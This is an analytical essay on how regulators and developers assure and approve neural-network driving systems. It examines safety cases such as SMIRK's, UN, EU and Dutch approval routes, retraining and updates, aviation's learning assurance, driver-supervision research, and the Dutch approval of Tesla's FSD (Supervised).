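Companies rarely publish complete safety cases, but Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published one for the learned pedestrian detector in SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs in a simulator. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, they followed AMLAS and produced all 34 of the documents, data sets and results it prescribes. They also published the software.

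SMIRK's operational design domain (ODD) is about as easy as possible: a rural road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When the radar detects an object less than four seconds from collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects objects that look unlike the training data, so that the car doesn't brake for something like a traffic cone.

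Among other requirements, SMIRK may miss the pedestrian in at most 7% of images taken within 50 metres. That limit is much looser than one in 100,000, but the camera takes ten images a second and SMIRK only assists a human driver. The team's hazard analysis rated a missed pedestrian as highly controllable because the driver can brake.

Engineers who hadn't helped develop the network tested it on nearly 209,000 new images. When the pedestrian was within 50 metres, the network alone missed them in 0.18% of images. Adding the anomaly detector sharply reduced false detections, but it also rejected real people, which raised the miss rate to 3.2%. This was still under the 7% limit, and the testers concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements.

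The average hides a problem. The test images showed three simulated people: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Borg and colleagues single out the child as the most troublesome group and show that the requirements still hold for children. But their published counts imply that about 2,600 of the 2,927 misses within 50 metres were of the construction worker. He appears in roughly 31,000 of those images, so the system missed him in about

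$$\frac{2{,}600}{31{,}000} \approx 8\%$$

of them, which is above the limit. A likely reason is that the development data contained only three people, all in ordinary or business clothes, so the anomaly detector treated work clothes as unfamiliar. SMIRK also keeps treating an object as an anomaly once it has rejected it, so later images can't correct the mistake.

In the simulated drives, SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 main pedestrian scenarios, including four with the construction worker. It avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which hit them at almost its full speed of 58 km/h. These results are good evidence that the parts work together, but 25 scenarios out of 2,430 possible combinations of conditions are too few to tell us much about rare failures.

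SMIRK has also never been used in the field, and Borg and colleagues insist that nobody should use it in a real vehicle. The safety case is still useful because it contains actual results, and a reader can find a weakness in them that Borg and colleagues didn't discuss.

### Two attempts on end-to-end driving

SMIRK's network has one narrow task with a checkable answer. A safety argument is much harder to make for an end-to-end system because its engineers may have no separate pedestrian detector to test. Guan and colleagues find that the public evidence for such systems is mostly benchmark results rather than "deployable safety certificates".

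Yu and colleagues built their safety case patterns around SimLingo, the simulated driving system that takes spoken or written instructions. They began with a conventional hazard analysis, which listed five functions of the system and nine driving situations, such as overtaking, reversing and waiting at an intersection. They then added safe events, which are the expected results when the system follows a harmless instruction. Including these events matters because a car that refused every instruction would never do anything dangerous but wouldn't be useful.

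The analysis led to two argument patterns, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for accepting safe ones. Both divide their main claim by driving situation. The instruction "Reverse" may be safe in an empty car park and dangerous with a pedestrian behind the car, so the engineers have to label each instruction as safe or dangerous for the situation. These labels partly replace the missing specification. An assessor can compare SimLingo's response with the label without knowing what happens inside the network.

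The method supports each lowest-level claim with the system's existing documentation. Yu and colleagues call the resulting arguments partial, and they describe no new tests of how often SimLingo rejects a dangerous instruction. The top-level argument also includes the goal that SimLingo processes camera information properly, but the two patterns don't develop it. SimLingo can refuse an instruction to hurry past the woman in the dark coat for the right reason only if it has detected her. The patterns are a sensible way to organise the new hazards that instructions create, but they do little to address the older hazard of faulty perception.

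Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, worked with Wayve, a British company whose AV2.0 system uses a single neural network for the whole driving task. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that adds defeaters, or reasons why a claim might be false, to the usual claims and evidence. An example of a defeater is "the test images contain no construction workers". Whoever writes the safety case has to answer each defeater or openly accept the remaining risk.

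Their framework divides the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe into 15 stages across three phases: requirements, testing, and the period after deployment. For each stage, the company must show that it has suitable people, tools, methods, materials and working conditions, and that it has checked the evidence for each of these five. That makes ten things to show per stage, and at least 150 in total.

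The company handles the missing specification outside the network, mainly through its development process. It documents the required behaviour and the ODD, scores the quality of the training data, and shows that competent people followed suitable procedures. For example, it provides the test planners' résumés as evidence that the right people planned the tests, and a report on their qualifications and experience as evidence that someone checked the résumés.

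The paper shows three of the 15 worksheets. They list the kinds of document that would support each claim, such as a requirements validation report or an audit report, but give no results from them. No row covers pedestrian detection, and the worksheets have no column for defeaters, one of the main features of Assurance 2.0. Wayve may well hold much stronger evidence, but the published example shows only where it would go. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their mostly qualitative measures of confidence are insufficient for complex evidence.

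### What developers publish and auditors examine

Developers have mostly published their methods rather than their safety cases. Uber's self-driving division released a safety case framework for anyone to use in July 2019, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. In 2023, Waymo published a description of how it builds a case, with claims written in plain language in a table, and used its collision avoidance tests as an example. Waymo has said that companies usually share their safety cases with regulators in confidence, because the cases often contain sensitive business information.

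Waymo (2025) reports that TÜV SÜD, an outside testing and certification company, audited how Waymo manages and assesses its safety case. The auditors reviewed Waymo's policies for writing claims, identifying evidence and running the overall process, and interviewed employees to check that they follow these policies. TÜV SÜD confirmed that the programme meets an international standard for assurance cases and an industry consortium's best practice guide.

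This is useful evidence that Waymo has a disciplined process. But the announcement describes no tests of the car and no recalculation of its failure rates, so it is little evidence that the claims in the safety case are true. Waymo published the announcement in November 2025, the same month it installed the school bus fix that didn't stop the violations. A company can follow a good process and still misjudge a particular fix, so the failed fix doesn't contradict the audit.

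### Looking for reasons to be wrong

People who write a safety case usually want to show that their system is safe, so they tend to look for evidence that supports this. Defeaters are meant to counter that tendency by making doubts a normal part of the document, but they help only if someone thinks of the right doubt. An engineer on SMIRK who had written "the anomaly detector may reject people in unusual clothes" would have known which figures to check, but others may be more likely to think of that doubt than the team that chose the three training figures.

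Independent assessors have less reason to protect the design, and they may have seen other systems fail. But Mobility Engineering reports that UL 4600 allows the independent assessor to be an employee of the company. An employee who knows the system well could find more faults than an outsider with a week to read the documents, but also has more to lose by delaying a launch.

It is also hard to say how much confidence the whole case deserves. Suppose a case has 150 parts, all of them must be true, and the assessor is 99% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the confidence in the whole is only

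$$0.99^{150} \approx 22\%.$$

To reach 95%, the assessor would have to be about 99.97% sure of each part. A defender can fairly reply that this is too pessimistic, because a test manager with little experience doesn't make a car dangerous, and several parts may back each other up. But then the overall confidence depends on how the parts overlap, and the dark coat example shows that they can also fail together.

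Measurable safety indicators, which UL 4600 calls for, are a better reply because they test the assumptions directly after deployment. Suppose the case assumes that the camera network misses at most one in 10,000 of the pedestrians that the lidar detects, and that the fleet passes two million such pedestrians a month. The company should expect at most about 200 misses a month. If it logs 300, the assumption is almost certainly wrong, and the company learns this within a month, perhaps before anyone is hurt. The indicator can't count pedestrians whom both sensors miss, and a car with only cameras would need a different indicator, such as how often the car detects someone unusually late.

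The public can't check most of this, since it sees neither the safety cases nor the indicators. An approval authority can, where the law requires the company to submit its case. SMIRK shows what outsiders could contribute, because the problem with the construction worker is visible from the published tables alone. It also shows why companies hesitate to publish. Borg and colleagues report that their industrial partners were very reluctant to attach their names to anything that might suggest liability, so the team largely removed the record of who had contributed what. Some secrecy about designs is reasonable, but a company could still publish its targets, indicators and known weaknesses without revealing its source code.

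### Organising the evidence

A safety case can take the place of proof under European and UN rules, which require a documented argument. But it can't replace the evidence its claims depend on. A company that needs 300,000 encounters to support its limit on missed pedestrians still needs all of them if it writes that limit into a safety case.

A good argument can reduce how much evidence a company needs. SMIRK can tolerate more missed pedestrians because a driver is there to brake, and a separate lidar check could justify a looser limit for a camera network. But the company then also has to support the claim that the driver is paying attention, or that the two sensors rarely miss the same person.

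A safety case therefore mostly organises the evidence. This is still very useful to an authority, which can reject a specific assumption or ask for a specific test instead of having to accept or refuse the whole system. It also helps when the software changes, because the company can trace which claims relied on the old version. If Wayve retrained its network, the résumés in its safety case would still be valid, but the driving test results would all be from the old network.

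## Is there an official route for approving the learned part itself?

UN and EU rules provide certificates for vehicles and for manufacturers' processes, but not for trained models. A driving network is allowed on the road as part of an approved vehicle, and no authority separately approves either the original network or a retrained version.

### What the certificates cover

Germany's vehicle authority, the KBA, can approve Level 4 vehicles under the EU regulation. The preconditions in KBA's *EU type approvals for motor vehicles with a fully automated driving function* include a certificate for the manufacturer's safety management system. The manufacturer therefore gets separate certificates for its process and its vehicle, which are relevant to the learned network but don't certify it.

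Authorities also encounter neural networks when applying older UN rules for braking, steering and driver assistance, several of which require a functional safety assessment. In November 2024, Britain presented a paper from its transport department, DfT's *Artificial Intelligence in road vehicles* (2024), and pointed out that the UN had no framework for assessing AI in these systems. Britain and Germany later made a joint proposal through UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the World Forum for vehicle rules. The proposal, UNECE's *AI* (2025), warned that authorities "lack a frame of reference" for auditing how companies develop AI. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its own training procedure, but has no agreed way to judge whether the procedure was good.

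In March 2025, the World Forum decided to set up a group on AI. A few months earlier, the United States had called a full regulatory framework premature, and the carmakers' association OICA did not want the group to add new requirements on top of general AI laws. The group's main product so far is UNECE's *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence*, which lists risks at each stage of a model's life and ways to manage them, mostly from existing standards. The risks listed in the May 2026 draft, UNECE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), include black-box behaviour, insufficient test coverage and concept drift, where real-world conditions gradually stop resembling the training data.

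The document is unfinished. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the World Forum extended the group's mandate by a year, a formal version is due in June 2027, and the drafters are under instructions to keep the language conceptual, not prescriptive. The finished text should therefore help auditors ask better questions, but it is unlikely to contain a pass mark. Sweden's representative said in March 2026 that authorities would eventually need clarity on how to assess AI.

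The World Forum has adopted one text on the subject, UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024). It recommends that companies validate AI systems before deployment, and that updates not "significantly modify certified functions" unless certification resumes. The drafters first called it a resolution but relabeled it as guidance because the work was not yet mature.

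### When one network does everything

Japan's October 2026 paper covers end-to-end systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it says these systems respond flexibly to traffic and rely less on detailed maps, but raises concerns about opaque decisions, poor reproducibility and the difficulty of finding the root cause of a crash.

Reproducing track test results is a problem, even though a network normally gives the same output for exactly the same input. The input is never exactly the same twice on a test track, because the light changes and the dummy pedestrian's coat hangs differently. If the car brakes in nine runs but not in the tenth, the assessor may never find out which difference mattered.

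If an end-to-end system hit the woman in the dark coat, investigators might have no list of detected objects to check. They could replay the recorded sensor data and perhaps see the system fail again, which would confirm the failure but not explain it. They could also lighten her coat in the recording and see whether the system then brakes. The result would be a useful clue, although an edited image may differ from a real one in other ways that affect the network.

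Japan, which hasn't proposed any requirements yet, suggests that the UN experts first identify the issues, then discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the rules. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the topic is on the work list for the second phase of the UN rules, with first drafts expected by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029.

The draft mandate for that phase calls for technology-neutral rules, so a requirement that applied only to end-to-end systems might conflict with it. The experts could avoid this by requiring every manufacturer, whatever its system's design, to show that it can reproduce a failure from recorded data.

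The Netherlands already has a procedure for end-to-end systems at Level 2. *ADAS L2 developments* (Gouweleeuw and Mostert, 2026) describes how the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, handles systems that may not meet all of UN Regulation 171, the rules for driver assistance that controls both steering and speed. According to the paper, this happens because engineers sometimes can't practically hold such a system to specific limits, and because traditional tests are hard to repeat with it. For example, a rule might give the car a fixed number of seconds to start changing lanes after it indicates. Engineers can write that limit into a hand-coded planner, but a network that learned from human drivers may wait longer if another car closes the gap.

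Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law allows exemptions for new technology that is incompatible with existing rules. The manufacturer has to explain the incompatibility and present test results showing that the technology provides at least the same level of safety as the exempted requirements. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, then checks the evidence in simulation, on a test track and on public roads, and audits the manufacturer's safety management. The first approval covers only a specific territory, such as one member state. RDW continues to monitor the vehicles and assesses how software updates affect the exemptions.

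This is the closest thing to an official route for end-to-end driving in the EU, but it still leads to approval of a vehicle or system, with exemptions, rather than of the learned part itself. The test of equivalence applies to the requirements that the system can't meet. If the exemption concerns the timing of lane changes, the manufacturer needs good evidence about lane changes, which is little help in estimating how often the network misses a pedestrian.

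### What happens after retraining

Suppose a company finds that its approved car often detects pedestrians in dark coats too late at dusk. It collects more images of such people and retrains the network. The new network then has to get into cars that are already on the road:

1. The engineers freeze the new network, so that it no longer changes.
2. They test it again, including in scenes that the old version handled well.
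3. The company assesses whether the update affects the vehicle's approval.
4. If it does, the company applies to the authority for an extension or a new approval.
5. The company records the update, informs the users and installs it.

Guichard (2021) described the same basic cycle of training, freezing, testing and deploying approved software. Cars do not keep learning as they drive. A UN paper on AI, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats a retrained model as a new version of the system, which needs new validation and assessment and a controlled update.

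UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 156* (2021) governs updates to all vehicle software and is binding in countries that apply it. An authority audits the manufacturer's update process and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. The authority also tests a sample vehicle to verify that the manufacturer has done what its documents describe.

For each update, the company has to consider whether the authority's file on the vehicle needs changing, whether old test results still cover the vehicle, and whether a changed function affects the approval. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) requires the company to keep records of each update, including its purpose, the systems it may affect, whether the company sought approval, and confirmation that the update passed verification and validation. The authority can ask to see these records, but the company is the first to judge whether an update affects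 the approval. If the company decides it doesn't, the authority may not see the update in advance.

This judgment is often manageable for ordinary software, because engineers can trace which functions a changed line of code affects. Retraining can change every weight in a network, so the old results may no longer hold, even for scenes where the engineers didn't mean to change the network's behavior.

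Measuring the difference is also hard. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the old network missed 2% of pedestrians at dusk and 0.10% by day, while the new one misses 1% and 0.12%. If one pedestrian in 20 appears at dusk, the new network is safer overall but slightly worse by day. If the company tests each version on 100,000 daytime pedestrians, it should expect about 100 misses from the old network and 120 from the new one. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in eleven even if the two were equally good, so the company could honestly record that daytime performance had not changed.

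Regular retraining makes it harder to keep approvals current. If a company retrains every month and each review takes six weeks, its cars never run the network its engineers currently consider safest. A single update may also affect approvals under several regulations.

Updating cars that customers already own raises a further legal problem, because type approval mainly covers new vehicles. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, listed harmonising national laws on updates after registration as an open point. UNECE's *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130* (2026) would add software provisions to 13 UN regulations and let manufacturers seek new approvals for registered vehicles. It was still pending in September 2026. Japan has asked, in UNECE's *Questions concerning RxSWIN procedures*, whether companies can make updates that affect an approval under regulations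 that lack these provisions.

A slow review can add risk by delaying a fix. Waymo took eight weeks after the school bus incident in Atlanta to install its fix on every car. A review before installation would have left the fault on the road for longer, though it might have revealed that the fix didn't work.

### Auditing the process instead

In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed an AI management system to the UN group on AI. An authority would audit how a company handles data, develops and validates models, controls changes and monitors cars in use. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the proposal is meant to avoid both AI-specific product tests and the re-approval of model updates. Regulation 156 already relies on an audited process for deciding which updates need approval. The Dutch proposal would go further by not requiring new approval for a retrained model, even if the car drove differently.

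There is a fair case for auditing the company's process. An authority can't interpret a network any better than the company can, and a few days of track tests would reveal little about rare failures. Auditors may do more good by checking that the company keeps its training and test images separate, or that it investigates near misses. The audit would also still apply to later versions, unlike test results.

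The objection to the Dutch proposal is that a good process can produce a bad update, as Waymo's failed school bus fix suggests. The first evidence from outside the company that an update is faulty might come after it is in use on public roads.

UNECE's *Proposal for "Challenges of AI Implementation"* (May 2026) instead recommends AI-specific requirements for data sets, test criteria and thresholds, with stricter measures as the potential risk rises. The UN has adopted neither proposal, and they could be combined. A company could commit in advance to the results that every new version must reach, including separate results for conditions such as dusk and groups such as children. It would go back to the authority only if a version fell short or it wanted to change the tests. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly lets makers of medical devices that use machine learning get planned changes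 authorised in advance, along with the method for testing them.

### Approving the driving system without the car

In October 2026, Britain's transport department and its vehicle authority also raised the possibility of approving a driving system as a "separate technical unit". UN rules already allow separate approvals for parts such as lighting and tyres. A supplier could have its driving system audited once and then sell it to several carmakers, so authorities would not have to repeat the assessment for every vehicle type.

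This would come closer to approving the model than anything in use today, but the unit would presumably include sensors, computers and conventional software too. It also can't be fully separate from the car. Suppose a network judges distance by where a person's feet appear in the image, and learned this from a camera 1.6 metres above the road. A carmaker then mounts the camera at 1.4 metres. A pedestrian 20 metres away now appears where the network expects someone at

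$$20 \times \frac{1.6}{1.4} \approx 23 \text{ metres.}$$

The network hasn't changed, but it now overestimates the distance by almost three metres. Different brakes or tyres could cause similar problems in later stages of the system.

The British paper recognises this and suggests validating the system in vehicles, with the supplier and carmaker sharing the safety management requirements. It also warns that the requirements may be hard to split, that one company may withhold information from the other, and that legal responsibility could become unclear. For example, if a car with the lower camera hit someone, the supplier could blame the mounting and the carmaker could blame the network. The paper presents initial considerations and does not include a draft rule.

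### How aviation does it

Aviation does have a number. For large aeroplanes, a failure that would be catastrophic has to be extremely improbable, which regulators interpret as about one in a billion flight hours. They derived this from the safety record of earlier aircraft. Serious accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of them came from failures of the aircraft's systems. The regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance among them:

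$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9} \text{ per flight hour.}$$

The 100 failures add up to $10^{-7}$ per hour, the same as the figure in the EU's footnote for driverless vehicles. However, the aviation figure counts accidents that may each kill hundreds of people, while the EU's counts individual deaths.

Developers of aircraft software have to follow a rigorous process rather than show that their code fails less than once in a billion hours. ISO 26262 also relies on process instead of a failure rate for code. The main aircraft software standard, DO-178C, assigns each program a level from A to E according to how serious its failure would be. At Level A, developers have to trace the code to its requirements and show that their tests cover it down to each condition in each decision.

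These checks reveal little about a neural network. Processing a single photograph uses practically every multiplication in the network, so one test can run nearly all the code whether or not the network recognises anything. No one can trace the network's weights to requirements either.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed "learning assurance", a set of steps for machine learning that its 2024 guidance adds to the usual development process. The applicant defines the conditions in which the model will operate, shows that the data cover them, and documents the training. It then verifies the trained model on separate data, and again in the form that will run on the aircraft.

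EASA also asks applicants to quantify how well the model's performance will carry over to new data. This is the closest an official text comes to the error bound in Premise 1, and it applies to the model itself. The known mathematical bounds for large networks are usually far too loose to be useful, so an applicant would have to rely heavily on test samples, which have the same limits as road testing.

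The guidance covers only models that finish learning before they enter service, in systems that assist a human or work alongside one. It excludes the most autonomous systems, which would be the closest equivalent of a driverless taxi. EASA followed it in November 2025 with a formal proposal for public comment. Neither document is binding. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been writing a joint process standard for machine learning in aviation, ARP6983/ED-324, which was still a draft when EASA opened the consultation.

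Much of learning assurance would suit cars, and developers who follow the University of York's AMLAS guidance already produce similar evidence. Aviation's operating conditions are harder to copy. One of EASA's examples is a camera system that helps a pilot land. Runways have standard markings and surveyed positions, and airports keep people off them, so engineers can describe fairly completely what the camera should see, which they can't do for a city street. A pilot is also trained on the particular aircraft and can often break off a landing and try again, whereas the car at dusk has half a second to respond. And airlines are used to software that stays the same for years, so a long assessment disrupts them less than it would a company that retrains every month.

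### What an authority could approve

| Subject of the approval | Where it exists | After retraining | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained model | Nowhere in UN or EU vehicle rules; EASA's guidance comes closest | The authority assesses the model again | Nobody can fully specify what the network should recognise |
| The company's process | Safety management audits and Regulation 156; proposed for AI by the Netherlands | The certificate stays valid | A good process can produce a bad model |
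| The vehicle or driving system | EU and UN type approval; Britain is exploring separate approval of the system | The company seeks an extension if the update affects the approval | Tests reveal little about rare failures |
| A restricted function | Traffic-jam driving and automated parking | There are fewer situations to test again | The car has to recognise when it is outside its limits |

An authority can use more than one of these approaches. BMW's traffic-jam system is a restricted function in an approved vehicle, and the EU already combines vehicle approval with audits of the manufacturer. A direct check of each new learned model is still missing. An authority could add a modest one without waiting for a complete specification, by keeping a secret set of recorded scenes and running every new version on them before release.

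If the collection held 30,000 varied scenes with pedestrians and the network missed no pedestrians, the authority could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 10,000 in similar scenes. That bound is far too loose to judge the risk of deaths, but the test would expose an update that made the network much worse at detecting, say, children. The authority would have to keep replacing the scenes, because each rejection would give the company a hint about what they contain.

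## Does keeping a human responsible solve the problem?

If nobody can prove how often a network misses a pedestrian, the obvious remedy is a driver who can brake when it does. The network then doesn't have to be nearly perfect, as long as it fails in ways and at times that the driver can correct.

### Errors times misses

In a supervised car, the rate of crashes that the system causes is

$$\text{crash rate} = e \times m$$

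where $e$ is how often the system makes an error that needs intervention, and $m$ is the probability that the driver misses it or reacts too late. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the system makes one such error per 10,000 km and the driver misses 0.1% of them:

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 0.001 = \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000} \text{ crashes per km.}$$

A mediocre system and an attentive driver together cause one crash in ten million kilometres, which neither could come close to separately.

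Now the engineers improve the system until it makes one error per 100,000 km. Someone who drives 12,000 km a year used to see an error about once a year, and now sees one about every eight years. That driver will very likely pay less attention. If the driver now misses 1% of errors, the crash rate is still one per 10 million km. At 5%, the crash rate is five times as high as before the improvement.

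Driver inattention can offset improvements in the system only up to the point where the driver misses every error. A system that makes one error per 100 million km would be safer than the original system and driver together, even if its driver were asleep. The difficulty is with systems in between, which are good enough for people to relax but not good enough to drive alone.

The miss rate also varies with the kind of error. Suppose 99% of errors develop slowly, such as drifting towards the wrong exit, and the driver misses 0.1% of these. The other 1% are sudden, like failing to detect the woman who steps out between the parked vans, and the driver misses 90% of those. The overall miss rate is

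$$0.99 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.9 \approx 1\%,$$

and the sudden errors, only one in a hundred, cause about 90% of the crashes. With half a second to spare, even a driver who is watching closely will usually be too late.

The formula counts only the crashes the system causes. The system may also prevent crashes, for instance by keeping the car in its lane when the driver dozes off, so a fair comparison with ordinary driving would have to include both.

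### Watching something that rarely fails

Psychologists have studied this kind of task since the Second World War. Mackworth (1948), working for the Royal Air Force, had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial in small, regular steps for two hours. They had to press a key whenever it made a double step, which happened twelve times per half-hour. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second. Driving is more interesting than watching a blank dial, and drivers have more at stake, but these observers had a signal to catch every few minutes, while a driver supervising an automated system might have one a year.

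A test-track experiment at Volvo, reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), comes closer to the real task. In it, 76 people supervised a car that steered and kept its distance almost flawlessly for about half an hour. Then the vehicle ahead moved aside to reveal a stationary object in the lane, and the car did not avoid it. Twenty-one drivers (28%) hit the object even though they were looking at it. Several had expected the car to avoid it.

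That figure comes from one staged hazard and isn't a general miss rate. If it did apply to every error, a system would have to go 2.8 million km between errors to keep the crash rate at one per ten million km. Drivers who looked at the object still hit it, and this result may be more important because cars mostly check attention by tracking where the driver looks.

In a field study, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) followed 20 drivers in Massachusetts for a month, half of whom had a car that could steer itself within its lane. After a month, those drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel, while using the steering feature. The group was small, and the study did not count crashes.

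Monitoring also changes drivers' behaviour, but not always as intended. In a later IIHS study, 14 people drove about 12,000 miles with Tesla's older Autopilot system, which at the time checked for hands on the wheel. They triggered 3,858 attention warnings. By the last week, warnings escalated about two-thirds less often than in the first, seemingly in part because the drivers had learned how long they could do something else before they had to touch the wheel. Eye tracking is a harder test to pass, but the Volvo experiment suggests that a driver could pass it without being ready to act.

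### The rules for supervised cars

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) has covered these Level 2 systems since September 2024. Its introduction states that drivers "always remain responsible for vehicle control" and must monitor the road and the system at all times. The manufacturer must design the car to check that they do.

The UN is expanding the regulation in stages. A first set of amendments took effect in September 2025, according to the Dutch infrastructure ministry's letter to parliament, *Kamerbrief voortgang voertuigautomatisering* (2026). These amendments let cars start manoeuvres such as lane changes by themselves on motorways, and let drivers take their hands off the wheel there. A second set, which the ministry expected to take effect in December 2026 or January 2027, lets cars start manoeuvres by themselves on all roads. Drivers still have to keep their hands on the wheel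 on roads other than motorways, according to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026).

According to GlobalAutoRegs, Norway's representative welcomed the draft's stricter driver monitoring but said more hands-off driving and more manoeuvres by the system could bring assistance too close to automated driving. ETSC shares this worry and adds that an eye tracker can't detect whether a driver who is looking at the road is thinking about something else.

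The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026) adds these assistance systems to the list of equipment allowed in cars produced in unlimited numbers. A driverless vehicle type can have at most 1,500 registrations a year unless it only parks itself. A manufacturer could therefore sell far more cars with the same network if drivers supervise it.

### Tesla in the Netherlands

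On 10 April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority RDW approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. FSD is an end-to-end system that relies on cameras and drives on motorways, rural roads and city streets. RDW stressed that a car with FSD is not self-driving and that the driver stays responsible.

Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must keep them free to take the wheel again immediately. Sensors check whether the driver's hands are free and eyes are on the road. If the driver seems inattentive, the car gives warnings that require a response. If the inattention continues, the driver temporarily can't switch the system on.

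FSD doesn't fully comply with Regulation 171, so RDW used the Article 39 exemption for new technology. BMW and Ford had earlier obtained exemptions for hands-off driving, but those were for motorways. Traficom (2026), Finland's transport agency, explains that some of Tesla's exemptions exist because the rules assume separate functions, such as lane keeping and lane changing, whereas an end-to-end system works as a single unit. Another exemption allows the system to adapt its speed to the surrounding traffic when it can't reliably determine the speed limit.

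RDW spent more than 18 months on the assessment. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published in June, reports more than 1,000 test runs by RDW and more than 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, including in busy cities and extreme weather. RDW also compared data from 1.8 million km that test vehicles had driven in Europe with FSD to data from recent Teslas without it. Its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis.

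This is a much more thorough examination than a few days on a track, but 1.8 million km is too short a distance to learn much about serious crashes. At the US death rate that RAND used, human drivers would cause about 0.01 deaths over that distance. In Finland, Tesla's own drivers ran the trials. If the same was true elsewhere, the data come from people whose job was to watch the system, and their miss rate is probably lower than that of a commuter in the third month of ownership.

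In April, RDW said that strict monitoring of the driver made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems". In June, it gave the same reason but claimed only that the system was "at least as safe as" them. The weaker claim is enough for Article 39, which requires equivalent safety. Neither claim compares a supervised Tesla with a car driven without assistance, and both depend on the monitoring working as well over months as it did in the assessment.

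Independent researchers also disputed some of Tesla's figures. NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Tesla gave RDW its own published safety statistics, which the researchers called misleading marketing. According to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026), RDW denied that Tesla had provided misleading data and said it never relied on the manufacturer's information alone. Both could be true, since RDW could have received weak statistics and based its decision on other evidence. But manufacturers share much of this evidence in confidence, so outsiders can't check what RDW based its decision on.

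### Twenty-four million kilometres

In June, RDW added that nearly 40,000 Teslas with FSD had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands since the approval "without any relevant incidents".

That is about 600 km per car. At the same US death rate, human drivers would cause about 0.16 deaths over 24 million km, and Dutch roads are safer than American ones. A fleet exactly as dangerous as those American drivers would have an 85% chance of getting through without a death. One ten times as dangerous would still have a 20% chance. By the usual zero-failure calculation, the record rules out, with 95% confidence, only death rates above

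$$\frac{3}{24 \text{ million km}} = \frac{1}{8 \text{ million km}},$$

which is about 18 times the American human rate.

The record could be much better evidence about injuries. American drivers would have caused 11 or 12 reported injuries over the same distance, so having none would be impressive if "relevant incidents" includes every injury crash. But RDW's statement doesn't define the term or make clear whether the system was switched on for all 24 million km.

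By late November, according to TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026), RDW said it had not needed to intervene over relevant incidents since April. This covers a longer period but may be a weaker claim, because an authority can learn of an incident and decide not to intervene. However, RDW receives Tesla's safety reports monthly instead of yearly, so it should notice a common fault fairly quickly.

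### Can the driver take over in time?

In its assessment, Traficom says that FSD often makes safer decisions than a human, reacts faster in many situations and could reduce accidents. But the agency also describes monitoring and intervention by the driver as the system's "primary means of risk management", and it was not yet satisfied that drivers could do this in Finnish conditions.

One concern was that a driver whose hands are in their lap has to find and grip a wheel that may be turning, while still watching the road. Some Teslas have an unusually shaped wheel, which makes this harder. Tesla warns in its manual that the car may suddenly make unexpected manoeuvres or mistakes. Because the system can react faster than a person, Traficom concluded that the driver has to anticipate its errors. This is hard for a driver who has seen the car make the same turn correctly many times.

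Icy roads add to the concern. In January, a Finnish official asked other regulators whether Tesla was really introducing "hands-free driving also on icy 80 km/h roads", according to ARY News' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show*.

ETSC had similar doubts about the evidence. Its *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) asked RDW to publish how hands-off driving affects reaction times, how the car treats a driver who is holding a phone, and how RDW had assessed overreliance over weeks and months. It cited 2024 IIHS research that found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. On this view, the safety benefit comes from automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping, which EU law already requires, and the other features only add convenience.

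The Dutch ministry's letter says that research finds a mostly positive effect of driver assistance on safety, but it uses the term for a wide range of systems, including mandatory ones such as emergency braking. Emergency braking intervenes only occasionally while the driver keeps driving, so it doesn't require the driver to supervise automation. The letter's finding is therefore compatible with supervision being a problem in systems that do the driving.

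ETSC also wrote to ministers in June. In *Tesla “FSD (Supervised)”* (2026), it asked who would investigate if something went wrong, because Europe has no equivalent of the NTSB or NHTSA to examine these systems in service.

### Speed, and a new name

Until November, a driver could let FSD go up to 50% above the speed limit it had detected. Traficom reports two justifications for this: the system sometimes misreads the limit and would otherwise drive too slowly, and a car that keeps strictly to the limit can disrupt faster traffic. The agency noted that the setting also enables deliberate speeding. In *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), ETSC called on governments to reject it.

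In the dusk example, a car travelling at 50 km/h that reacts quickly can just stop for the pedestrian 20 metres ahead. At 75 km/h, braking alone takes 27 metres, so the car would hit her at about 38 km/h even if it reacted with no delay.

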